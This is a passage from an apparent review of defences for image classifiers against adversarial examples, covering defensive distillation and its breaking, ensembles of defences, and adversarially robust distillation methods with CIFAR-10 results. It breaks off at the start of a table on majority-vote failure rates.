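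Jung and Song tested this on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255, so their results, unlike E-SMAD's, can be compared with those for other defences. The full network, a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters, had a robust accuracy of 48.02%. The group had 48.13% with 2.2 million parameters in total, and ran 1.86 times as fast. Clean accuracy was 86.13% against 87.05%. The group also did better than the best single network pruned to the same total size, which had a robust accuracy of 45.36%. Early stopping might have confused the attacks, but the group's robust accuracy was still 48.11% without it.

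With half of the original parameters instead of a fifth, the group reached 52.35%, more than four points above the full network. Part of the group's advantage may come from two loss terms that Jung and Song used to train the group but not the full network. One discourages confident mistakes, and the other keeps the sub-models sparse. When they removed both terms, the robust accuracy of the smaller group fell from 48.13% to 28.94%.

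## The case that neither distillation nor averaging removes the weakness

Jung and Song's group trains on adversarial examples, while E-SMAD relies instead on high-temperature distillation and averaging. Sceptics hold that neither step removes the adversarial examples. They think a high temperature only hides them from some attacks, and that an attacker can treat the averaged students as a single network. The first objection goes back to an earlier defence that used distillation on one network, looked very strong at first, and failed within a year.

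### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues gave the student the same architecture as the teacher because they wanted resistance to attack rather than a smaller model. The defender trains the teacher on the labels with its logits divided by a temperature T, then records its probabilities for every training image at the same temperature. The defender then trains the student on those probabilities, also at T, and runs the finished student at temperature 1.

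They tested it with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. The attack uses gradients to find the pixels that most favour a chosen wrong class, sets them to an extreme value, and stops if it hasn't succeeded after 112 changes, a seventh of the pixels in an MNIST image. They targeted all nine wrong classes for each of 100 test images, making 900 attempts per network.

| Distillation temperature | Attack success on MNIST | Attack success on CIFAR-10 |
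|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91.00% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67.00% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Distillation at temperature 1 made little difference, so the protection depended on using a higher temperature, as it did in E-SMAD.

The gradients shrank too, by factors of up to 10³⁰. At temperature 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother classifier, one whose output hardly changes when the input changes a little. They also argued that the defence would not start an arms race, since it was unclear how an attacker who knew about it could exploit that knowledge.

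### Why the attacks failed

Their mathematical argument concerns how fast the probability pᵢ of a class changes with the image:

∇ₓpᵢ = (pᵢ / T) · ( ∇ₓzᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇ₓzⱼ )

If the logits z stay fixed, a higher T makes this gradient smaller. But training at temperature T makes the logits about T times as large, as with E-SMAD's teacher. The gradients of the logits then grow by the same factor, T cancels out, and the network is as sensitive as an ordinary one. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this growth on MNIST, where the average size of the logit vector was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at temperature 100.

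When the student runs at temperature 1, nothing divides these enlarged logits any more. Take two classes, and let m be the gap between the true class's logit and the other one. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the true logit has the size

1 / (1 + eᵐ)

When the correct class's logit exceeds the other logit by m, the cross-entropy gradient on each logit has a size of about e⁻ᵐ. A gap of 5 gives a gradient of about 0.0067. If training at temperature 20 stretches the gap to 100, the gradient falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which 32-bit arithmetic may round to zero. Standard software can lose the gradient on the correct class's logit much sooner, because it adds e⁻ᵐ to 1 and the sum rounds back to 1. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that this happens once the gap passes 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic or 36.7 in 64-bit. The gradient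 on the other logit stays above zero until the gap reaches about 88 in 32-bit arithmetic.

Rounding gradient entries to zero matters more than shrinking them. FGSM, BIM and PGD use only the sign of each entry, so a value of 10⁻²⁰ is as useful to them as 0.01, but a value of zero gives them no direction.

Distillation leaves the decision boundary where it was. An attacker who divides the logits by 20 restores the gap of 5 between them and gets a usable gradient.

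The 2015 results contained a hint of this. At temperature 20, the CIFAR-10 student classified 81.39% of the test images correctly. Its average confidence was 81.06% with every wrong answer counted as zero, so its average confidence in its correct answers was about 99.6%. Papernot and colleagues considered the higher confidence an advantage.

### The break and the reply

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence on MNIST at temperature 100 and repaired the pixel attack. One version of the attack had failed because it used the softmax probabilities, whose gradient had vanished. Another used the logits and had a gradient, but it weighted all logits equally, so it could reject a useful pixel because the logit of a very unlikely class would rise from −100 to −90, which has no effect on the answer. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T before softmax and slightly changed the rule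 for choosing pixels. Their attack then reached the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of the images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an undistilled network, though they warn that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

A month later, Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with three new methods. Each method minimised a different measure of the change to the image: the number of changed pixels, the L2 norm or the L∞ norm. All three succeeded every time.

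| Size of the change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 norm | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ norm | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the attacker needed changes nearly twice as large by two of the three distance measures. But when the attacker could choose the easiest wrong class, the average L2 change was only 0.36, below the usual limit of 0.5. On MNIST, they varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found no relation between temperature and the size of the L2 change (correlation −0.05).

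A second attack broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. It used adversarial examples made for an ordinary network, with the wrong class leading by a wide margin, and fed them to the distilled one. With a logit margin of 40, nearly all of them transferred. Between two ordinary networks a margin of about 20 was enough, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it.

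The Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) uses only the predicted class, so enlarged logits cannot affect it. It starts from random noise that the network already misclassifies and moves towards the original image in small random steps, keeping each step only if the network still misclassifies the image. The paper reports squared distances. Taking square roots shows that the typical adversarial example was about 8% further from the original on the distilled MNIST network than on the ordinary one, and about 50% further on CIFAR-10. Retraining had therefore moved the boundary somewhat, but far less than a fall in attack success from 88% to 5% suggests.

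Papernot and McDaniel (2016) replied in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, dated 19 July, with a test of FGSM on MNIST. At ε = 0.3, the attack succeeded on 88.03% of the digits against an ordinary network and on fewer than 1.5% against one distilled at temperature 100. This showed that the defence could stop a second standard attack, but it did not answer the objection, because the reply neither mentions nor repeats the modified pixel attack. In the defence's favour, Carlini and Wagner report that distillation still resists FGSM after the attacker divides the logits by T, though they could not explain why. This does little for the defence, because an attacker can use a stronger method.

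Within a year, Papernot and McDaniel accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could evade their original method. They name two causes, gradient masking and transfer from a substitute model, the second of which they had helped to demonstrate in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). Their revised defence keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, giving up the high temperature that E-SMAD later relied on. It runs the first network 20 times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, measures how much the logits vary, and trains the second network to put uncertain inputs into an extra "outlier" class. On MNIST, the only dataset they tried, transferred attacks did about as well as white-box ones, which is some evidence against masking.

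### The claim returns

Researchers are still interested in high temperature as a defence. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on the CIFAR-10 labels at various temperatures, without a teacher, and ran it at temperature 1. Under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 0% after training at temperature 1 and 94.29% after training at temperature 100. This would be remarkable, since Jung and Song's adversarially trained network was 48% accurate under AutoAttack at the same budget.

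Xuan and colleagues argue that the gradients were not weakened, because the attacks also ran at temperature 1. The example with two logits suggests that they were, since moving from temperature 100 to temperature 1 makes the gradient vanish. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which normally works on the logits, supports this reading, since it cut the same network's accuracy to 37.32%. On the network trained at temperature 1, PGD had been the stronger attack, leaving 0% accuracy while Carlini-Wagner left 19.19%. The change of temperature reversed this order so completely that it probably disabled PGD. The experiment also suggests that a defender can get the apparent robustness without any distillation.

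The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists defensive distillation among the available defences but describes it as insufficient on its own.

### A test on text

Text offers a useful check because an attacker cannot change a word by 8/255, as they could a pixel value. In *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019) trained small convolutional networks to sort news articles into four categories and to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Their attack ranks the words of a text by gradient. Starting with the most influential, it deletes adverbs and inserts or substitutes synonyms, common typing errors and words typical of another category. In one case, inserting the word "Yukos" into a basketball report changed its classification from sports to world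 news.

The attack succeeded on 96% to 98% of the texts against networks distilled at temperatures from 10 to 40, compared with just over 98% without distillation. Distillation therefore gave little protection, yet it considerably reduced accuracy on unaltered film reviews, from 88.5% to between 78.0% and 82.5%. Adversarial texts made for an undistilled network also fooled the distilled networks nearly as often as they fooled a retrained undistilled one. For news articles, the rates were about 33% and 37% respectively.

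Soll and colleagues explain the failure through gradient masking. Their attack uses the gradient only to decide which word to change first and never adds it to the input, so shrinking every gradient by the same factor leaves the order of the words unchanged. This attack too had no stated limit on the number of changes, so the number of altered words is a fairer measure than the success rate. For news articles, distillation raised the mean from 3.5 to between 3.9 and 4.5, while the median stayed at two. Distillation therefore made the attack slightly harder, about the same result as in the image experiments once those attacks worked properly.

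### An average is one function

The second objection concerns the ensemble. Suppose K students each compute a logit for class i, and the ensemble averages them:

z̄ᵢ(x) = (1/K) Σₖ zᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾(x),  ∇ₓz̄ᵢ(x) = (1/K) Σₖ ∇ₓzᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

The average of differentiable functions is differentiable, and its gradient is the average of their gradients. An ensemble of K students is therefore one wide network with K separate branches and an averaging step at the end. A white-box attacker can run PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack on it without modification. Each attack step takes K gradient computations instead of one, but the defender also needs K times the computation for every answer. If the students were trained at high temperature, the attacker first divides their logits by that temperature.

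Under such an attack, the members' errors are no longer independent, so the assumption behind the majority-vote figures fails. The attack searches for perturbations on which the members' errors coincide, and it needs to find only one per image.

In practice, the averaged function can still have a gradient that is useless to an attacker. An ensemble that averages probabilities, such as that of Grefenstette and colleagues, applies a softmax inside each member. A member with a logit gap of 100 then contributes almost nothing to the gradient, although it still counts fully towards the ensemble's answer. The attack may fail for this reason alone, so the attacker should use the members' logits instead. The argument also does not directly cover systems such as EI-MTD, which use one randomly chosen student per request and compute no average.

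### Ensembles of weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three combinations of defences in *Adversarial Example Defenses* to see whether individually weak defences become strong together. For each combination, they took 100 random test images, kept the correctly classified ones, and searched for the smallest successful L2 change to each using a white-box attack adapted to the defence.

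The first combination was feature squeezing, which classifies three versions of an image: the original, one with fewer colours, and one with smoothed pixels. It flags the image as adversarial if the three sets of probabilities differ too much. The two simplifications should complement each other, because reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The attack evaded the combination on every image. On MNIST the average change was 4.76, which is 23.3% more than the 3.86 needed against colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 the average change was smaller for the combination (0.60) than for colour reduction alone (0.95). Adding a defence should not make the attacker's task easier, so the search against colour reduction alone had probably missed closer adversarial examples.

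The second, called specialists+1, resembles an ensemble of small models more closely. For MNIST it has 21 classifiers. One handles all ten digits, ten each handle a digit's most frequent confusions, and ten handle the remaining digits in each case. If all the classifiers responsible for a digit agree on it, the system accepts that answer. Otherwise it takes a majority vote, and weak support for the winner suggests an attack. He and colleagues added up the members' losses and minimised

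‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ J( Fⱼ(x′), t )

where t is the attacker's chosen class, J is a penalty that falls as classifier Fⱼ moves towards t, and the sum covers every classifier that can answer t. For every image they found a change that made all of these classifiers agree on the wrong digit. Its average size was 2.50, or 81.2% more than for a single classifier. Part of that increase may come from the comparison itself. The attack on the specialists had to reach a randomly chosen digit, while the figure for the single classifier appears to come from an attack that could settle for any wrong answer.

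The third combination joined three attack detectors that different teams had designed independently, and rejected a CIFAR-10 image if any of them flagged it. The attacker had to fool the classifier and keep every detector below its threshold. The required change to the image grew from 0.11 to 0.18. He and colleagues report this as a 60% increase and describe the change as still imperceptible.

They suspected that transfer made the task easy, and tested this by making adversarial examples against one detector at a time.

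| Examples made against | Fooled Gong's detector | Fooled Metzen's detector | Fooled Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Feinman's detector added little to the other two, because nearly every example that fooled one of them also fooled it. Only about one in five examples transferred in the opposite direction, yet the joint attack succeeded with a small change to the input. Low transfer between members is therefore weak evidence of safety, because it only measures attacks that target a single member.

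None of the three combinations averages distilled students, so these experiments bear on E-SMAD only by analogy. They also don't rule out ensembles that make attacks harder. Most of the combinations did force an attacker to change the image more, and a moderate increase can matter when the size of the change is limited. If the nearest adversarial example moves from an L2 distance of 0.4 to 0.6, the image becomes robust to changes of up to 0.5. *ATHENA* (2020) is more hopeful, arguing that weak defences can complement each other if they are numerous and diverse enough.

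A simple calculation shows how much averaging could help. Suppose that K students behave linearly near an image, favour the right class by the same margin, and each misclassify the image only when it is changed by an L2 length of at least r. If their gradients all point in the same direction, the smallest change that defeats the average also has length r. If the gradients are equally long and at right angles to one another, the averaged gradient is shorter than each student's by a factor of √K, while the margin stays the same. The attacker then needs a change of length r√K, or 1.73r for three students. One-function attacks work in both cases, but the size of the change they need depends on how differently the students respond to the same change.

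## The case for starting from a robust teacher

Averaging can at best multiply the students' existing resistance, so it does little for students that have almost none. The third view of the defence therefore holds that robustness has to come from training on adversarial examples, and that distillation is useful because it passes some of a large network's robustness to small ones. On this view the teacher must itself be robust, but E-SMAD's teacher was trained only on unaltered images.

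### What a robust teacher passes on

In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 (2.3 million parameters) on CIFAR-10, varying whether the teacher was robust and whether the student was trained on adversarial examples. They then attacked each student with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Teacher | Student's training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
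|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | unaltered | 93.5% | 0.0% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | unaltered | 76.9% | 38.2% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | adversarial | 84.2% | 44.6% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | adversarial | 79.5% | 50.2% |
| None, labels only | adversarial | 80.5% | 46.9% |

The student in the top row learned from an ordinary teacher at temperature 30 and had no robustness. E-SMAD's students did much better under BIM, but their teacher was trained at temperature 20, which enlarges the logits. Goldblum and colleagues apparently trained their teacher at temperature 1, so their student learned logits of ordinary size and PGD had a usable gradient.

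With a robust teacher, a student trained without adversarial examples reached 38.2% accuracy under attack. Training the student on adversarial examples had a larger effect, giving 44.6% even with an ordinary teacher. The best student combined adversarial training with a robust teacher, and scored 5.6 points higher than with an ordinary teacher and 3.3 points higher than with labels alone.

Robustness learned from unaltered images is also fragile. When the teacher was an adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10, which has 46.2 million parameters, the student's accuracy under PGD was only 5.5%. Its clean accuracy was 92.5%, compared with the teacher's 84.4%, so it had presumably learned cues that the teacher ignores because an attacker can easily change them. Training on the true labels encourages the student to use such cues. With the robust ResNet-18 as teacher, giving the labels 1% of the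 weight in the loss cut the student's accuracy under PGD from 38.2% to 28.4%, and giving them 5% cut it to 9.7%. Temperature hardly mattered, since accuracy under PGD was 38.6% at temperature 10 and 38.7% at 100. In defensive distillation, by contrast, nearly all of the apparent protection came from the temperature.

### From ARD to AdaAD

Adversarial distillation combines distillation with adversarial training. Like adversarial training, each method alternates between attacking the current student to find an altered image x′ within the budget and updating the student to lower a loss. Here, t(x) denotes the teacher's probabilities for an image x, and s(x) denotes the student's.

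ARD, the method of Goldblum and colleagues, uses the same attack as adversarial training. PGD looks for the x′ that maximises CE(y, s(x′)), the student's cross-entropy on the true label. The update then minimises

L = α · T² · KL( t(x) ‖ s(x′) ) + (1 − α) · CE( y, s(x) )

The student therefore learns to give the altered image the probabilities that the teacher gives the original. In most experiments α was 1, so training used the labels only to generate the attack. With a more robust WideResNet as teacher, MobileNetV2 reached 50.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered this only to 50.0%, whereas a model that relied on gradient masking would probably have lost much more.

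That WideResNet had trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises a network for giving different probabilities to an image and its altered version. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, observed that TRADES is already a kind of distillation in which the network serves as its own teacher. Their method, RSLAD, removes the labels altogether. The attack maximises KL( t(x) ‖ s(x′) ), so it looks for the image on which the student departs furthest from the teacher's original answer, and the update minimises

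L = (1 − α) · KL( t(x) ‖ s(x) ) + α · KL( t(x) ‖ s(x′) )

RSLAD keeps the temperature at 1 because Zi and colleagues found that a robust teacher's probabilities need no further softening. With the same teacher, RSLAD improved on ARD's accuracy under AutoAttack, from 49.19% to 51.49% for a ResNet-18 student and from 48.34% to 50.17% for a MobileNetV2 student.

ARD and RSLAD both use the teacher's answer on the original image as a fixed target. Suppose a robust teacher gives a photograph 70% cat and 20% dog, but gives an altered version 50% cat and 40% dog. Both methods train the student to answer 70% and 20% on the altered version too, which asks it to be steadier than its teacher. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, argue that fixed targets often make students too smooth. In their method, AdaAD,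 the teacher also processes the altered image. The attack maximises KL( t(x′) ‖ s(x′) ), the disagreement between the two networks on the same input, and the update minimises

L = λ · KL( t(x′) ‖ s(x′) ) + (1 − λ) · KL( t(x) ‖ s(x) )

Huang and colleagues reported 54.23% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with AdaAD. AdaAD takes more compute than ARD because every attack step needs the teacher's gradient, while ARD can compute the teacher's outputs in advance and store them. The extra compute seems necessary, since robustness drops significantly when PGD on the student alone replaces AdaAD's attack, according to *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023). That paper's method, IGDM, adds a term that makes the student's output change in the same way as the teacher's when the perturbation is added and when it is subtracted.

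Goldblum and colleagues had already tried both of these ideas in 2019. Using the KL divergence in the attack lowered clean accuracy and did not improve robust accuracy, and using t(x′) as the target lowered both accuracies. RSLAD and AdaAD each changed several things at once, so their gains may depend on the combination of changes or on the teacher.

### The methods compared under AutoAttack

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, reran the earlier methods with a single teacher and added their own, CGARD. Its attack step looks for two altered images at once. One, x′, makes the student err. The other, x″, must leave the teacher at least as confident in the true class as the original image does. The student then learns to answer on x′ as the teacher answers on each of them:

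L = (1 − α) · KL( t(x″) ‖ s(x′) ) + α · KL( t(x′) ‖ s(x′) )

with α = 0.7. The table gives a selection of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. Squeeze training, which also produced the teacher, is a form of adversarial training that pairs high-loss and low-loss versions of each image but uses no separate teacher.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack |
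|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.28% | 0.00% | 91.82% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 82.50% | 48.04% | 79.99% | 45.11% |
| TRADES | 82.78% | 47.63% | 80.98% | 46.51% |
| Squeeze training | 83.43% | 50.01% | 80.05% | 47.12% |
| ARD | 83.29% | 50.01% | 81.80% | 48.67% |
| RSLAD | 82.98% | 51.49% | 83.11% | 50.28% |
| AdaAD | 84.28% | 52.02% | 83.86% | 49.95% |
| CGARD | 82.96% | 52.46% | 82.19% | 50.86% |

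The teacher, a WideResNet-34-10, had a clean accuracy of 84.75% and a robust accuracy of 54.33%.

Adversarial training accounts for most of the robustness. It raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy from zero to 48%, and the best distillation method added another 4.4 points. On ResNet-18, ARD did not improve on squeeze training, while CGARD improved on it by 2.5 points. The teacher helped the smaller MobileNetV2 more, with CGARD beating squeeze training by 3.7 points. Compared with ordinary training, CGARD lowered clean accuracy by 12.3 points on ResNet-18 and 9.6 on MobileNetV2.

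The ranking of the newest methods is less certain. On ResNet-18, CGARD's lead over AdaAD in robust accuracy is 0.44 points, or 44 of the 10,000 test images, and its clean accuracy is 1.32 points lower. Results for a single method can differ by more than that lead between reproductions. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES reached 47.63% robust accuracy in this comparison but 49.23% in the experiments of Zi and colleagues.

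Gradient masking probably explains little of these results. Li and colleagues made PGD images on a robust WideResNet and transferred them to the CGARD student, which classified 66.94% of them correctly. White-box PGD, which uses the student's own gradients, lowered accuracy further, to 56.47%, as expected if those gradients aren't masked.

The same team tried using the student to improve its teacher. In *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a trained student supplies targets for 20 further epochs of teacher training, then trains for another 30 epochs under the revised teacher. A weak student could pass its mistakes to the teacher, but *CARD* proves that the teacher will predict the true class if the student favours that class by a probability margin m and the KL divergence between the student's output and the teacher's is below m²/2. If the student gives the true class 60% and the runner-up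 30%, m is 0.3 and the divergence must stay below 0.045. On CIFAR-10, one cycle raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.03 to 0.79 points, and a second changed it by at most 0.12 points in either direction.

### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

The CGARD ResNet-18 came within two points of its teacher with a quarter of the parameters. A stronger teacher seems the obvious way to improve it further. Lee and Chung (2025) tested this in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, using six methods to distil 15 robust networks from the public collection RobustBench into ResNet-18 students. The table shows five of the teachers, with the average AutoAttack accuracy of each teacher's six students. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher scored 46.46%.

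| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Students' average robust accuracy | Share of transferable examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 43.17% | 20% |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.20% | 68% |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.38% | 42.05% | 15% |
| WRN-34-10 | 56.94% | 51.87% | 98% |
| ResNet-18 | 55.54% | 45.37% | 37% |

The most robust teacher in the study produced students that were worse than a network trained without a teacher. Zi and colleagues had seen a milder version of this and suggested that a student stops benefiting once the teacher becomes too large for it. Size alone can't explain the harm, because the ResNet-18 teacher had the same architecture as its students and still made them worse. The students of two other WRN-28-10 teachers also had very different averages, 41.81% and 48.50%.

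The last column shows how many training images have a student adversarial example that also disturbs the teacher. An example counts if the teacher's output on it is at least as close to its output under the worst-case attack on the teacher as to its output on the original image. When few examples transfer, the teacher still assigns nearly all its probability to the true class on images that fool the student, so its probabilities differ little from ordinary labels.

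The students of such teachers show robust overfitting. Their accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising, while their accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls. Lee and Chung tested whether the teacher's confidence causes this by mixing the true labels into the outputs of one of the better teachers in the table, the WRN-70-16. The more of the label they mixed in, the more the student overfitted. This is better evidence than a comparison between teachers, because teachers also differ in their training data and methods.

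### Images that a small network cannot learn robustly

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, traced the overfitting to particular training images. For each architecture they trained 60 networks, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and took each network at its peak robust accuracy. They then attacked all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with 10-step PGD. All 60 MobileNetV2 networks failed on the same 8,979 images, 18% of the training set. The number was 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WRN-34-10. They call these images robustly unlearnable. Larger networks can classify most of the MobileNetV2 set under attack, so most of those images are not faulty or mislabelled.

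A small network can still memorise these images if training continues past the peak. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of ResNet-18's unlearnable images and trained a new ResNet-18 adversarially. It reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on the shuffled labels, and its robust test accuracy changed over training almost exactly as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images seriously reduced robust test accuracy. The network had evidently learned little that generalised from the unlearnable images, even when their labels were correct.

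They also proved a version of this mechanism in a simplified model with two classes. Each image consists of several patches, one carrying a real feature and the rest random noise. Most images carry a feature that the student can use, but a few carry one that it cannot. The student is a two-layer network whose weights are constrained to stay at right angles to the second feature throughout training, so it cannot learn that feature. Good and bad teachers both classify the learnable images reliably. On the other images, a good teacher gives the two classes roughly equal probability, while a bad teacher gives the correct class a high probability. The bad teacher is the more capable network, and is called bad only because of its effect on this student.

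The loss shows why confidence does harm. Let a be the teacher's score in favour of the true class, m the student's score on the altered image, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The derivative of the distillation loss with respect to m is

σ(m) − σ(a)

On an unlearnable image the student starts with m near 0, so σ(m) is about one half. If the teacher is undecided, a = 0 and the derivative is zero, so training leaves m unchanged. If the teacher is confident, σ(a) is close to 1 and the derivative is about −1/2, so training keeps raising m. Because the student cannot learn the real feature in that image, it can only raise m by memorising the image's noise. An attacker can later add the memorised pattern to a new image and overpower the feature that the student did learn. In the model, robust test error goes to zero under a good teacher but stays at or above one half, up to a vanishing term, under a bad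 one. Adversarial training on labels fails in the same way, because a label acts like a teacher that is always certain.

The proof needs strong assumptions. It assumes the student's blindness instead of deriving it from the network's size. During training, the attacker may change only the patch with the real feature, and the attack budget must be larger than the noise but smaller than the feature. The number of dimensions must also grow at least as fast as the square of the number of training images. CIFAR-10 is far from meeting this condition, with 50,000 training images of only 3,072 numbers each. Lee and Chung's simulation, with 200 images and 100 dimensions, also fell far short, yet the students behaved as predicted.

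An experiment on real photographs supports the mechanism more directly. Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable CIFAR-10 images with unlearnable ones and trained ResNet-18 students on the resulting set. As the share of unlearnable images rose, robust test accuracy fell for adversarial training and for a student of the WRN-28-10 teacher in the table above, but remained stable for a student of the WRN-34-10 teacher.

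The two papers differ somewhat on the cause. The 2025 paper rejects the capacity gap as the main bottleneck, while the 2026 paper's explanation depends on features that a small student cannot represent. The two are compatible if a student's size determines which images it cannot learn and the teacher's confidence determines how much harm those images do. Another experiment in the 2026 paper fits this reading. A ResNet-18 student learned from a ResNet-18 teacher saved either at its peak or at the end of training. The peak teacher reduced the student's overfitting, while the final, overfitted teacher worsened it, although both were the same size as the student.

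### Choosing a teacher or reweighting its answers

The theory suggests a way to choose a teacher before distilling from it. The defender trains one reference network adversarially and collects the training images it still gets wrong at its peak performance. The defender then makes PGD examples from these images and measures the entropy of each candidate teacher's answers, −Σ p log p, averaged over the images. Entropy ranges from zero for certainty to 2.30 for an even spread over ten classes, and higher is better. Across the RobustBench teachers, Lee and Chung found that the students' robust accuracy correlated strongly and positively with this entropy, but negatively with the teachers' own robust accuracy.

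One comparison used two teachers at opposite ends of the entropy scale. The confident teacher had an entropy of 0.059, about what a network has when it gives 99% probability to one class, and a robust accuracy of 66.10%. The uncertain teacher had an entropy of 1.882, equivalent to an even spread over six or seven classes, and a robust accuracy of 57.71%. Averaged over five distillation methods, students of the confident teacher scored 40.68% under AutoAttack, and students of the uncertain teacher scored 50.59%. Their clean accuracy was about the same, at 84.3% and 85.1% respectively.

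These figures come from the end of training, so they overstate the difference for anyone who would stop earlier. Under PGD, the final gap between the two groups was 12.5 points. The confident teacher's students had lost 7.2 points since their peak and the others only 0.5, so stopping each student at its peak would reduce the gap to nearly six points. The choice of teacher would still make more difference than the choice between ARD and CGARD.

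A defender who cannot choose the teacher can give its answers different weights. The 2025 paper proposes SAAD, which multiplies each image's distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's answer on the student's adversarial example:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ H( t(xᵢ′) ) · Lᵢ

SAAD then gives little weight to images on which the teacher is certain. With the WRN-94-16 teacher, ResNet-18 trained with SAAD scored 50.34% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.94% for the best earlier distillation method in that test and 46.46% for TRADES without a teacher. MobileNetV2 scored 49.88% with SAAD, compared with 43.57% with earlier distillation. A variant reuses the down-weighted images for ordinary distillation without an attack. With the WRN-28-10 teacher, it raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 83.69% to 86.39% but lowered its robust accuracy from 50.35% to 49.72%.

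Discarding the unhelpful images outright works less well. After 90 epochs on the full training set, Lee and Chung continued training one RSLAD student on only the 4,839 transferable images. It scored 44.00%, slightly below the 44.42% of a student that kept all 50,000. A student that continued on the other 45,161 images scored 43.05%.

SAAD helps more with an unsuitable teacher than with a suitable one. With a suitable teacher, it scored 52.69%, slightly above IGDM's 52.55%. Both scores are higher than SAAD's best result with the much more robust WRN-94-16, so a defender who can choose freely gains more from picking a suitable teacher than from reweighting an unsuitable one.

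### Several teachers and several students

Another group of methods trains one student with several teachers. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) uses an ordinary teacher to supply targets for unaltered images and a robust one to supply targets for adversarial images. It balances the entropy of the teachers' predictions and the speed at which the student learns from each, so that neither dominates. The main purpose is to recover clean accuracy. *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (2024) reports that an earlier version of this method achieved high clean accuracy but was seldom the most robust. It uses several robust teachers instead, and the student's clean and robust accuracy both improved with more teachers, more varied architectures and a mix of adversarial training methods among the teachers.

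This defence differs from an ensemble of students. The variety among the teachers shapes the training targets for a single network, which runs once per image with no other models to outvote it when it fails. A defender could combine the two approaches by giving each student a different teacher.

All the robust accuracies in this section are for single students. Goldblum and colleagues suggested making many students from one robust teacher, so that the slow adversarial training would happen only once, but they did not combine the students or attack them as a group. By their figures, this saves time only when the students are distilled on unaltered images, which took 5.1 hours per student on one graphics card but transferred robustness unreliably. An ARD student took 41.1 hours, the same as adversarial training without a teacher, so three would take more than 120 hours.

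Two of the systems described earlier come close to such a test. EI-MTD distils six small students from a robust teacher, but it uses one of them at random for its answer and was tested only against black-box attacks. Jung and Song ran AutoAttack on a whole group, but its members were pruned and adversarially trained without a teacher's probabilities. Three ResNet-18 students trained with CGARD would each have a robust accuracy of about 52%, and how much averaging could add to that depends on how often the same altered image fools all three.

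## Whether students of one teacher are fooled by the same inputs

A majority vote of three students is right only when at least two of them are right. If an attack fools each student on a share p of the images and the students fail independently, the vote fails on a share 3p² − 2p³. If they always fail on the same images, the vote fails on a share p, the same as a single student.

| Each student fails on | Vote fails, independent failures | Vote fails, identical failures |
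|---|---|---|
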